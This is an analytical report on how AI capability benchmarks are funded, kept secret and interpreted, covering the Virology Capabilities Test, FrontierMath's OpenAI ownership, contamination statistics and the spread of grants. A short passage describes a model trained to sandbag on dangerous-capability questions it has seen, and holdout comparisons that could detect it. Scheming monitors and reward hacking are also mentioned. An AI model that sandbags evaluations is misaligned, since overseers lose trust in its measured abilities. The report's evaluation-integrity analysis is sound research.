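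McCaslin's team found that company reports more often fall short. Companies frequently leave out basic details of their methods, or alter a public benchmark without clearly explaining the change. Anthropic's weapons-planning trial, for example, is a valuable test, but it is less useful if outsiders cannot examine how the company ran it.

The same questions are useful for Cybench, even though STREAM doesn't currently cover hacking. To interpret a score of 100%, a reader needs to know that Anthropic ran 35 of the 40 tasks, and ideally which five it left out. The reader also needs to know how many attempts the score allows. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* reports that Opus 4.6 scored about 100% with 30 attempts per task, a much easier standard than the single attempt in Anthropic's later comparison.

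Haste also leads to ordinary mistakes. McCaslin's team warns that testers work under intense time pressure before a release, and the joint US AISI and UK AISI report on o1 contains what looks like a resulting error. o1's score on the British apprentice-level hacking tasks is 46% in the summary but 36% in the detailed results. The higher figure matches Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score, which is ten points above the lower one.

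STREAM allows a company to omit details that would help an attacker from its public report if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and prints a statement from that body in the report.

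## The Virology Capabilities Test and FrontierMath: who may see the questions

Because anyone can download Cybench, nobody can be sure how many of its solutions were in newer models' training data. Test developers can avoid this problem by keeping some or all of their questions in a private holdout set.

Builders have two reasons to keep questions private. One is contamination, which happens when a model meets the test questions in training, so that its score partly measures memory. Companies train models on text from the web, which includes published questions and answers. A company may also choose to train on test questions. In November 2025 Anthropic corrected its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which had wrongly stated that the model's training included only the public training items of ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles. Anthropic had also trained on the public test items. It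 could still report a meaningful score on the benchmark's "semi-private" puzzles because it had not trained on them.

A company can spoil a test without training on it. Engineers who have the questions and answers can score many small experimental models and keep whichever changes raise the score. After enough rounds, the score on those questions has improved more than the underlying ability.

The other reason to keep questions private is that detailed questions about dangerous laboratory work, with correct answers attached, could help the people the test is meant to guard against. To prevent this, the test's builder has to hide every dangerous question from the public, but can show them to developers' safety staff. Preventing contamination only requires hiding a representative sample of the questions from AI developers.

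With either kind of secrecy, outsiders can't check whether the answer key is right or whether the questions resemble real work. Whoever holds the questions also decides which models get tested, when, and on what terms. Secrecy is rarely complete, because testing a company's model usually means sending the questions to the company's computers. Some companies offer a service that keeps no logs, but the tester has to take their word for it.

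### How SecureBio built the virology test

Access to the Virology Capabilities Test's questions is restricted mainly because they are hazardous. SecureBio built the test with the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, using money from the AI Safety Fund, and released the results in April 2025.

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the team built the test. It recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and nearly six years on average. The team could not explain the project well in cold emails, so it did much of its recruiting at a virology conference. From their own laboratory experience, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions, each about an experiment that had gone wrong or needed a next step. Other experts reviewed and edited every question without knowing who wrote it. The team then had non-experts try the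 questions using web search and dropped those they could answer. That left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image. The team also left out a small part of virology that it judged too hazardous to cover even in a restricted test.

For a human comparison, virologists answered questions only in the areas they had named as their specialties, and averaged 22.1%. The format partly explains the low score. SecureBio's closed-format tests ask for every correct option and give no partial credit. With five options there are 31 possible selections, so a random guess succeeds about 3% of the time.

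| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| Virologists, in their own specialties | 22.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% |
| o3, the best model at release | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 54% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | About 61% |

o3 beat 94% of the virologists on matched sets of questions. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* and *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describe the later tests that produced the last two scores. The GPT-6.2 Astra score excludes questions the model refused, so it measures the model's knowledge, not what an ordinary customer could get from it.

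Specialists got nearly four in five questions wrong in their own specialties, which is surprising. SecureBio's explanation is that each answer is the consensus of a few virologists, that individual experts are worse at finding that consensus than the team expected, and that models have absorbed it from a huge amount of text. That may be right, but SecureBio also found a few questions on which AI systems consistently disagreed with the experts' answer key. If the key is sometimes wrong, both the human and the AI scores are off, and even a perfect virologist would score below 100%. Because the test isn't public, only people with access can read the disputed questions and give an opinion.

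### Who gets the virology test, and on what terms

According to the Frontier Model Forum, the Virology Capabilities Test is available to safety teams, regulators and academics who work on AI and biological safety. Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that the major laboratories share the test through the Forum. TakeoverBench chose it for that reason for *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks AI risks. In *Frontier Red Team*, Anthropic used the test to show that Claude had gone from below world-class experts to comfortably above them within a year.

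Smaller developers have used the test too, though often only in part. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a coding model that was tested only on the 101 questions without images, where it was roughly level with the human experts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a later version of the test with 279 questions, of which 107 need no image. It gives the experts' score on those 107 as 21.1% and warns readers not to treat the model's result as a score on the full test. The warning is good practice because readers might otherwise compare scores from different sets of questions.

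A developer that runs and marks the test itself presumably has the answers. SecureBio also tests models on developers' behalf, which keeps more out of their hands. In its published principles, SecureBio commits to the following for the private tests it runs:

- It does not give companies the solutions or the scoring rules.
- It reports only summary scores, so that a company cannot work out which questions its model failed.
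- It forbids companies to train on any part of a test.
- It keeps a further holdout set that no outsider sees, and regularly compares scores on it with scores on the rest.
- It plants canary strings, distinctive pieces of text that help to show whether a document has leaked.

SecureBio sometimes asks companies to pay for an assessment and discloses whether they did, but it refuses any payment that depends on the result. Companies can ask it to remove confidential business information from a report, but not unfavorable findings.

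These terms also give SecureBio a good deal of power. It can decline to run a test if it thinks the protections against harmful use are inadequate, and a skeptical academic has no public copy to run instead. SecureBio partly offsets this by publishing scores for models from nine companies on a public dashboard. Outsiders can follow the trend, but they can't inspect the questions.

Secrecy may have kept the test useful for longer. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk had saturated quickly, and named the virology test as an exception. The effect of secrecy is hard to separate from that of difficulty, since SecureBio had already filtered out anything a search could answer. SecureBio also wrote a revised version that makes shortcuts harder. GPT-6.2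 Astra scored about 61% on both versions, which suggests that shortcuts contributed little to its score, if the two are otherwise equally hard.

### Does a high score mean useful help in a laboratory?

When the test came out, its builders disagreed somewhat about how much to infer from its scores. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary from the Center for AI Safety's side of the project, treated the score as a reasonable proxy for useful ability in virology and concluded that public models were already making misuse easier. SecureBio was more cautious, noting that the test does not measure hazard itself because it covers standard methods that researchers use every day. It also anticipated the objection that someone who can ask such detailed questions already knows a lot of virology, and answered that manuals, tutorials and AI models themselves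 could bring a beginner to the point where the test's questions arise.

The uplift study that the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio funded directly tested that answer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The team chose those models partly for their scores on the virology test. Participants worked for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Of the people with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, against 6.6% of those without.

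That difference could easily be due to chance. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The team had planned for completion rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. After the fact, the team pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a reduction) to 2.6. People with AI also tended to get further through each procedure. The trial therefore rules out a very large benefit for novices using mid-2025 models, but not a modest one.

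Hong's team suggests that experts wrote the benchmark questions in technical language, and that beginners, unlike experts, often cannot spot a bad answer and ask a better question. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense for skills people learn by watching.

Another explanation is that the models were not good enough. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the models had often given wrong advice on steps that needed no manual skill. Models from 2026 no longer made several of those mistakes and handled badly written prompts better. The researchers came from RAND and SecureBio, which built the benchmark and was defending the relevance of AI knowledge against a trial that seemed to undercut it. Their argument is still plausible, and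 another trial with current models could test it. But it doesn't justify the 2025 reading of the scores, because the mid-2025 models had already beaten most virologists on the test when they gave novices that bad advice.

The test is safest to use as evidence about the advice a model gives to someone who knows how to ask. The virologists who took part seem to have seen it that way. Nearly all expected a model with such scores to speed up their research, but none of those SecureBio asked was using one in the laboratory.

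The Forum and Sentinel Bio, which funded the trial, also had one representative each on the advisory board that approved its publication. Hong's team states that the funders had no authority over the design, but a board without them would have been more clearly independent, which matters for a result that AI companies were likely to welcome.

### How OpenAI came to own FrontierMath

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of original problems by more than 60 mathematicians, in November 2024. Nothing in the problems is dangerous, so the only reason to hide them was to prevent contamination. The developer most likely to benefit from seeing them funded the benchmark.

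Epoch AI described its agreement with OpenAI in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. After approaching several possible funders, Epoch AI agreed to produce 300 problems for OpenAI. OpenAI owns the problems and has them and their solutions, except for a holdout set of 50. Epoch AI may test any company's model and publish the result, but it cannot give the problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.

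The public knew none of this at the launch. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name the company and received it only around 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced its o3 model with a score of about 25% on FrontierMath. Epoch AI added a line to its paper that day thanking OpenAI for its support, but did not mention who owned the problems or who could see them.

In January 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many of the contributing mathematicians had not known about the funding. They had signed confidentiality agreements and followed instructions not to discuss problems by email or write them up in common online tools, to stop the questions from leaking to AI companies. Some would probably have declined to contribute if they had known that OpenAI would get the answers.

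Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI apologized in the comments. He wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from revealing the source of the money and OpenAI's access, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. According to Epoch AI's formal statement, the contract did allow it to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, but it told only some of them. OpenAI's terms therefore explain why the mathematicians did not hear the company's name, but Epoch AI was responsible for not telling some of them that a company was paying. Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they start.

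Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Commenters asked for the promise in writing. One of the contributing mathematicians replied that even a written promise would not reassure him much, since nobody outside the company could check it and companies often fail to notice what is in their training data. Others thought the concern should instead be that OpenAI could use the answers to test every experimental model on FrontierMath, an advantage its rivals did not have. Several of them said that an outside test of each finished model, by contrast, would give the company a score but no tool for improving its models.

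Besiroglu described the holdout set as an existing safeguard, but Epoch AI's lead mathematician wrote at about the same time that his team was still developing it, and the formal statement uses the word "finalizing". OpenAI had therefore announced its score before anyone could check it independently. The lead mathematician thought the score was genuine but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it yet. OpenAI would receive the questions for the 50 holdout problems but not the solutions. This is weaker than full secrecy, because a company that has the questions can pay mathematicians to solve them.

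According to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Epoch AI's September 2025 figures put GPT-5 first with 24.83% and o3 behind four other models. No model had yet reached the score OpenAI announced for o3 nine months earlier. Contamination could explain the gap, but so could a difference in computing power. Coefficient Giving noted in its 2025 call that OpenAI had run the test itself, had access to the benchmark, and had let o3 use far more computing power than earlier models.

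A philanthropy might have been able to pay for FrontierMath instead. One commenter on LessWrong estimated its cost at $400,000 to $2 million, within the range Open Philanthropy expected to spend on a benchmark. But Open Philanthropy's 2023 call excluded tests in which a model only answers questions, and FrontierMath was closer to that than to a professional's everyday work. Open Philanthropy was already a major supporter of Epoch AI's general work, and in March 2025 it gave $70,000 for improvements to FrontierMath, according to Epoch AI's *Support us*.

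Epoch AI has since used a tighter procedure for FrontierMath's hardest level, Tier 4, which has 50 problems that professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote as short research projects. For *AI co-mathematician* (2026), Epoch AI staff typed the problems into the AI system and collected the answers themselves, while the developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work. The system solved 23 of 48 problems, excluding two published samples. This procedure is slow and works only if the tester can operate the system without help.

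Four months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on Tier 4, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Some of the problems had been meant to resist AI for decades. Keeping a test private protects it against leaks, but models that really improve will saturate it as fast as a public one.

### What a gap between public and private scores reveals

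A holdout set is useful only if somebody compares a model's scores on the private and exposed questions. Suppose a developer has seen 250 of a benchmark's questions but not the other 50, the split Epoch AI described for FrontierMath, and its model can solve 30% of such questions without having memorized the answers. If the model has memorized the answers to a tenth of the exposed questions, it gets those right and solves 30% of the rest, for a score of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 37%. It scores about 30% on the private questions.

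| Exposed answers memorized | Score on 250 exposed questions | Score on 50 private questions | Gap | 95% margin of error on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% | 0 points | ±14 points |
| 10% | 37% | 30% | 7 points | ±14 points |
| 20% | 44% | 30% | 14 points | ±14 points |
| 30% | 51% | 30% | 21 points | ±14 points |

A 21-point gap is clear evidence that something is wrong, but chance alone could easily produce a 7-point gap, even though a gap that size adds nearly a quarter to the model's true score in this example. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small private set. To distinguish a 7-point gap from chance, the builder would need about 350 questions in each set, and would still miss the gap about half the time.

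LAB-Bench has the same problem within its categories. FutureHouse's private set may work well for detecting contamination over the whole benchmark, but only 33 of the public questions are about cloning. If FutureHouse had held back another 33, it could reliably detect only a gap of about 24 points or more between the public and private scores of a model that gets about half of them right.

A model can also score lower on the private questions without any contamination if those questions are harder. Evaluators can check this by running an older model whose training ended before the benchmark came out. If it scores the same on both sets, they are probably about equally hard, and a newer model's gap is stronger evidence of contamination.

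A company gains from a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, so it might train its model to sandbag on the questions it has seen. The model would then do much better on the private questions. SecureBio's comparisons between its holdout sets and its other questions could detect both sandbagging and inflated scores, if the sets are large enough.

### Release terms compared

| Test or funding rule | What the public gets | What the builder or another party holds back | Main reason |
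|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | All tasks and code | Nothing | None |
| LAB-Bench | 1,967 questions | A private set | Contamination |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Scores and a description of the method | The questions, which vetted safety teams, regulators and academics can get | Hazard |
| FrontierMath | A few sample problems | The rest; OpenAI has 250 of the 300 commissioned problems with their solutions | Contamination |
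| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call | The published part of each benchmark | A representative private set | Contamination |
| AI Safety Fund's 2024 calls | Open-source release by preference | Whatever the applicant can show would cause harm or breach privacy | Hazard |

The two funders wrote rules for different problems. Open Philanthropy's requirement does not specify who should hold the private set or decide which models to run on it. This matters because, with FrontierMath, OpenAI could have met a requirement that only called for a private set while still owning every problem.

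The AI Safety Fund's biosecurity call allowed exceptions to open release for harm and privacy but did not list contamination as a reason. A team that wanted to withhold a fifth of a harmless benchmark would have had to argue for an exception to a rule that favored full release. Four of the fund's donors were AI companies, the groups such a team would most want to keep from seeing the questions. The fund's approach works better for the virology test, because the people who might misuse the questions are members of the public, and the companies' safety teams need the questions for their work.

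## Did the money tilt research toward catastrophic risks?

Critics think these programs mostly funded tests of catastrophic risks, such as engineered pandemics, while neglecting harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation.

That criticism combines three claims: that the programs favored catastrophic risks, that AI evaluation as a whole moved toward those risks, and that the programs' money caused the move. A list of grants can test the first claim. Testing the second requires counting evaluations by topic before and after 2023, and testing the third requires estimating what researchers would have done without the grants.

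### What the published grants paid for

The table covers 54 grants from Open Philanthropy, the AI Safety Fund and the UK's Systemic Safety Grants. It includes only grants with a public record that gives the recipient and the project and links them to one of these programs. Each grant counts once, under the harm or skill in its title or description. "Loss of control" means AI systems acting against people's intentions. "General ability" means professional or scientific skills with no stated link to a danger.

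| Risk area | Open Philanthropy, grants | Open Philanthropy, dollars | AI Safety Fund, grants | UK Systemic Safety Grants | All grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | 1 | $2.9 million | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| Cybersecurity | 7 | $11.6 million | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Autonomy and AI research | 6 | $4.0 million | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Loss of control | 0 | – | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Societal harms | 0 | – | 0 | 15 | 15 |
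| General ability | 7 | $5.3 million | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Several areas | 0 | – | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 21 | $23.8 million | 13 | 20 | 54 |

The Open Philanthropy columns combine 20 grants from the 2023 call with the one grant that a public record clearly ties to the 2025 call. The 20 include $739,866 to Koushik Sen's team at UC Berkeley for a software engineering benchmark, which brings the identifiable grants from the 2023 call to $20.4 million.

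The table leaves out Anthropic's grants, because the company published no list of them. It also leaves out ten of the AI Safety Fund's first 12 grants, which the Frontier Model Forum has described only in general terms, and Open Philanthropy's $2 million companion call on real-world impacts, some of which would count as societal.

Societal harms received more grants than any other category. But all 15 came from one British program, at up to £200,000 each, so they total at most £3 million, or about $3.8 million. The three programs spent roughly $38 million, including the AI Safety Fund's undescribed grants, so societal harms received at most a tenth of the money.

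Very little of that tenth paid for testing models. The AI Security Institute supported projects on wearable devices, AI training for union workers and the use of synthetic data in developing autonomous vehicles. Judging by their titles, 33 of the 54 grants paid for evaluations, and only one of those dealt with a societal harm. It funded the study of whether models can work out where someone took a photograph.

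Several of these placements are debatable. Open Philanthropy paid FutureHouse to test biology research skills, and the Good Ventures record does not mention weapons. The grant is under biology because the American AI safety institute used the resulting benchmark, LAB-Bench, to study biological abilities, but it could as easily be under general ability. Moving it there would lower the share of Open Philanthropy's money that went to hacking, biology, autonomy and AI research from 78% to about 65%. FutureHouse's grant from the AI Safety Fund could also go under either heading. SecureBio's 2025 project is under biology because that is SecureBio's specialty, although the project's title refers only to "large-scale harm".

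The loss-of-control row is the least certain, because only Apollo Research's monitors for scheming clearly belong there. The other seven projects include studies of how AI agents compete, cooperate or punish one another, and an Oxford project on how an AI system should choose between options that are hard to compare. Cybersecurity is only partly a catastrophic risk, because an agent that can break into a power station can also help ordinary criminals steal money.

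Two of the funders stated a preference for research on catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call required benchmarks to concern global catastrophic risks, and the Frontier Model Forum (2024) described its fund's main purpose as developing new evaluations and ways of testing "potentially dangerous capabilities of frontier systems". In the 2023 call, a benchmark of accounting was as eligible as one of hacking, but 60% of the identifiable money went to hacking, autonomy and AI research, or 74% counting the FutureHouse grant. Reviewers may have preferred those topics, or applicants may have proposed them more often. Distinguishing these explanations would require the rejected proposals, which funders seldom release.

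The table probably understates the British tilt. It leaves out the UK institute's £5 million contract for research on hacking and autonomy, its bounty on autonomy, and the Alignment Project, which is omitted because most of its money does not pay for evaluations. The AI Security Institute put the project's funding at £27 million, nearly seven times the first-phase budget of the Systemic Safety Grants. The UK was the only one of the four funders known to have paid for much research on societal harms, but it spent far more on keeping AI systems under human control.

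### Did the whole field move?

In October 2023, the month the Forum announced the AI Safety Fund, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues published *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, which surveyed existing safety evaluations. They described capability evaluations as the main approach at the time and argued that these were not enough, because context determines whether a capability causes harm. Their framework adds two layers, human interaction and systemic impacts. For a chatbot that gives medical advice, a capability test would check whether the advice is correct. A study of human interaction would look at whether patients understand and follow it, and a study of systemic impacts would look at what happens to clinics when thousands of patients rely on it.

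Testers were therefore concentrating on capabilities before any of the four programs had paid for a test. This is a useful baseline, but it is little evidence about catastrophic risks, since a test of arithmetic is a capability evaluation too. The programs also covered the other two layers, human interaction through uplift studies and systemic impacts through the Systemic Safety Grants. But they mostly applied the human-interaction layer to biology and hacking, not to medical advice or hiring.

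For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by authors at five companies and six American universities. With help from a language model, they classified 1,178 of these as safety and reliability research. They separately searched titles and abstracts for eight subjects they considered risky once a product is in use, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. After adjusting for how many authors each institution contributed, they found 217 academic papers and 67 corporate ones on these subjects, or 6% and 4% of the respective totals.

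These shares are small, but they can't show a decline because they cover more than five years as a single period. They are also shares of all generative AI research, most of which has nothing to do with safety. The keywords mix the two kinds of risk. "Phishing" counts as misinformation, although it was one of Open Philanthropy's examples of a dangerous ability. "Reward hacking", in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task, counts as a behavioral risk, although people who fear losing control of AI have long worried about it.

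The evidence of a shift is stronger for companies' own research. Strauss's team found that corporate papers increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, while corporate interest in bias declined. Academics continued to study bias. If the field shifted, companies shifted much further than the universities, which received many of the grants.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) covers 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely by third parties. It scores each one from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result) on seven social impacts: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties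 2.64.

That gap is probably exaggerated. The team found many of the outside papers by searching for each subject, so those papers cover it in detail, but the team counted developers' reports even if they skipped the subject.

Reuel's team also found that developers were reporting less on bias and environmental costs over time. Meta reported its bias evaluations in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release. The average score for environmental reporting fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released three years later, although the first figure comes from only four models. Bias scores followed a much less steady trend, averaging 1.0 for models released in the third quarter of 2023, 0.23 for those released a year later, and 1.09 for those released a year after that.

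Neither study covers the other half of the claim, that tests of catastrophic risks grew as tests of social harms shrank. Reuel's team excluded joint testing reports from METR, Apollo Research and the UK institute because they dealt with subjects outside its scope, such as biosecurity. Strauss's team had no separate category for dangerous capabilities. Measuring a shift would require classifying both kinds of evaluation under the same rules and comparing them over time.

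### Did the grants cause it?

The grants came too late to explain much of what these studies found. Strauss's sample ends in March 2025, before the AI Safety Fund had chosen its second group of grantees. Most of the dated grants from Open Philanthropy's 2023 call went out between March and September 2024, so few papers from the funded projects can be in the sample.

Developers gave other reasons for reporting less, none of them related to grants. Reuel's team interviewed ten people from companies and nonprofits that build models. One said that "given the current political climate", bias was something "we downplay". The same person said that evaluations often run only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator. Another said that companies leave out environmental costs so as not to look bad. But all ten interviewees worked for developers, so their answers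 are weak evidence of how university researchers choose topics when a funder offers them a million dollars.

Strauss's team also blames commercial incentives, along with a philosophy centered on existential risk, which it traces from early writing on superintelligence into company research and later into university centers. This influence is plausible but hard to test, and the evidence for it is a history of shared ideas and people. If the account is right, the same ideas influenced the companies and the philanthropists, and the grants may be another effect of those ideas rather than the cause of the shift.

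Companies also have more influence over other researchers than the grants are likely to have had. In Strauss's sample, adjusted for authorship, the universities published 3,578 papers and the companies 1,527, but the companies' papers had 119,845 citations and the universities' 78,858. A doctoral student choosing a topic in 2024 could see that many of the widely cited papers came from the companies.

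The grants must have changed what some people worked on, but it is unclear how many of them would otherwise have studied social harms. Narasimhan's group at Princeton had already released a software engineering benchmark when it won its grant for another. SecureBio worked on biosecurity long before the AI Safety Fund gave it money, and its virologists were unlikely to take up research on bias. The people most likely to have switched are engineers who build test environments, because the same person can simulate a company network for a hacking test or a recruitment office for a discrimination test.

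Comparing what applicants who barely won grants and those who barely lost published over the next few years would provide strong evidence. A lottery would allow an even better comparison, because winners and losers would differ only by chance. The UK institute reserved the right to choose part of its shortlist for the Systemic Safety Grants this way, so if it did, that comparison is possible.

### A small circle of funders

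Critics can make a stronger case about concentration, because many of the same people and organizations appear on both sides of these grants.

- Eric Schmidt's foundation, Schmidt Sciences, gave to the AI Safety Fund. FutureHouse names Schmidt as its main funder, and it won grants from both Open Philanthropy and the AI Safety Fund.
- Jaan Tallinn also gave to the AI Safety Fund. A single round of grants associated with the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which included a separate gift from Tallinn to MIT, came to $21.29 million.
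- Open Philanthropy gave FAR.AI $12 million to distribute to other researchers, according to FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* page. At the time, FAR.AI considered only researchers whom established experts had nominated.
- Daniel Kang of the University of Illinois received or led the work on four awards from Open Philanthropy, worth $2.36 million in total. They include $680,000 for research on AI benchmarks, listed in the grants database of Open Philanthropy.

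At least four of the AI Safety Fund's 11 winners in 2025 had also received money from Open Philanthropy: FAR.AI, FutureHouse, SecureBio and the University of Illinois. Some overlap is unavoidable in such a small field. The AI Safety Fund (2024) also asked applicants for permission to show their proposals to other potential funders. This could help applicants with good proposals find money elsewhere, but it wouldn't help those with unfashionable subjects if the other funders shared the same outlook.

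The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation gave money to the AI Safety Fund and also helped pay for Strauss's research, which criticizes the field for neglecting everyday harms.

Critics can also object that the companies' safety frameworks determine what outsiders get paid to measure. Anthropic wanted tests for its safety levels, and Open Philanthropy justified its 2025 call partly by citing the companies' if-then commitments. These frameworks set thresholds for abilities such as weapons design and hacking. No company has promised to pause training if a model discriminates against job applicants, so the frameworks create no demand for tests of such discrimination.

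The objection applies better to Anthropic's safety-level tests than to Open Philanthropy's call. Open Philanthropy left biological weapons out of its four priorities, though they were central to the companies' concerns. It also included abilities that weren't prominent in Anthropic's call, such as adapting to an unfamiliar opponent. Its threat models came largely from its own long-standing interest in global catastrophes.

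The companies made broader promises to the White House in 2023. According to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, they agreed to test their models for societal risks as well as for chemical, biological and hacking dangers. Separately, they agreed to give priority to research on societal risks, including bias and privacy. The Forum presented the AI Safety Fund as part of fulfilling a different commitment from the same set, to help outsiders find flaws. Of the topics in the fund's open calls, the closest to a societal harm was the authentication of synthetic media.

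Nothing in the commitments prevented this. According to Wang's team, they included no mechanism for monitoring whether companies kept them. Based on public evidence up to the end of 2024, the 16 signatories met an average of 53% of the team's criteria. The Forum's six members scored highest, so they were keeping more of their promises than the other companies, even if their joint fund supported only some of those promises.

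### What other money paid for

Defenders of the programs reply that other bodies fund research on present harms, so a funder that specializes in catastrophic risk balances the field. For research on bias, other funding did exist, so the defense is at least partly right. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation and Amazon agreed to spend up to $10 million each over three years on fairness in AI, about as much as the identifiable grants from Open Philanthropy's 2023 call. The 211 third-party sources in Reuel's study also show that outsiders were evaluating social harms without help from these four programs, though the study does not identify who funded them.

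But coverage is uneven. Reuel's team found that only 8% of developers' reports mentioned the working conditions of data labelers and content moderators, and that outsiders had hardly studied those conditions. Outside evaluators also tend to choose popular models, most of them American or Chinese, so they pay much less attention to models built for smaller languages and markets.

More grants would not solve some of these problems. Outsiders cannot estimate a model's carbon emissions without knowing how much computing went into it and where the data center is, and one interviewee said that some computing providers won't even give a zip code. They also cannot study labelers' pay if the developer doesn't disclose whom it hired. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call asked for research on outside access to models, but these evaluators need company records.

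Public programs for AI safety were also small. Brooks (2025), in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*, describes ten Canadian grants of $100,000 each for one year. Together they cost about as much as one average grant from Open Philanthropy's 2023 call, or less if the amounts are in Canadian dollars. Each could support up to two postdoctoral researchers, but could not pay for both a realistic test environment and professionals to attempt its tasks.

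The difference in scale weakens the defense. Open Philanthropy's 2023 criticism of short question sets also applies to tests of bias. A model's answers to questions about stereotypes are weak evidence of whether an agent that screens hundreds of job applications will reject qualified women, and a realistic test of that would cost about as much as a realistic test of hacking. The programs may have left cheap research on social harms to others, and there may have been no one else ready to pay for the expensive research.

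A fuller check would require sorting the grants of Schmidt Sciences, the National Science Foundation and the European Union's research programs by topic and year. This would take a lot of work, because a single university grant for trustworthy AI research may fund a new algorithm, a bias test and a doctoral student.

### Money from the companies under test

Company money can also affect results, whatever the topic. The best evidence comes from medicine. In a Cochrane review published in 2017, company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices reached favorable conclusions about a third more often than other studies, and standard measures of study quality did not explain the difference. A sponsor can get this result without falsifying anything, by choosing a weak rival treatment for the comparison or avoiding questions that might have an unwelcome answer.

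The evidence on AI is thinner and covers companies' own papers, not the work they fund. In Strauss's sample, universities published 2.3 papers for every corporate paper overall. On misinformation, universities published 53 papers and companies published 8. On accuracy, which includes hallucinations and coding errors, the counts were 28 and 24, so companies studied it more than their overall output would predict. Both subjects are embarrassing for companies, but inaccurate answers also drive away customers. The pattern fits commercial interest better than a general reluctance to publish bad news, though it rests on very few papers.

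Four of the AI Safety Fund's donors were AI companies, so it had the most reason to show that donors did not sway the research. Its safeguards, such as the outside administrator and the conflict-of-interest policy, covered the choice of grantees. They would not have prevented donors from influencing research by choosing the question, as drug companies do, since the fund set its own topics and required grantees to study deployed models.

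The published results don't show an obvious bias toward the donors. In the Virology Capabilities Test, models beat most specialists, which is worrying. A model also scored well on the bacterial benchmark, while the novice trial, which the Forum funded with Sentinel Bio, found no clear benefit from AI. Three results are too few to reveal a pattern. It is also hard to say which results the donors would prefer, since a high virology score may worry a regulator but impress a pharmaceutical company looking for a research assistant.

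The clearest failure of disclosure occurred outside the pooled fund, when OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath under a contract that kept the company's name from the mathematicians who wrote the problems. A pooled fund with a public donor list makes such secrecy less likely because applicants know who is funding them.

Philanthropic money has fewer of these problems but is still tied to the industry. When Anthropic raised $124 million in 2021, Tallinn led the investment, and Schmidt and Moskovitz took part. Open Philanthropy and the AI Safety Fund therefore both drew on donors who had invested in a company whose models their grantees would test. An investor may sincerely want to know whether the models are dangerous, and Tallinn and Moskovitz were giving money to reduce risks from AI before Anthropic existed. But judging how independent a test is still involves looking at the donors' investments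 as well as whether a company is among the donors.

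## New benchmarks or better methods

These funders mostly paid for new tests rather than research on testing methods. A new benchmark measures one set of abilities, and only until models can do all its tasks, while methodology research can improve many tests at once.

### The grants sorted by product

The table sorts 57 published grants by what the recipients set out to produce, based on the grants' titles and descriptions. "New benchmark" covers any new set of test tasks. "Tools and access" covers testing software and ways for outsiders to access a model. Most of the "other" projects are not evaluations.

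| Program | New benchmark | Uplift study | Methodology research | Tools and access | Other | Grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2023 call | 23 (100%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 23 |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 call | 1 (100%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AI Safety Fund | 6 (46%) | 1 (8%) | 1 (8%) | 1 (8%) | 4 (31%) | 13 |
| UK Systemic Safety Grants | 3 (15%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 (85%) | 20 |
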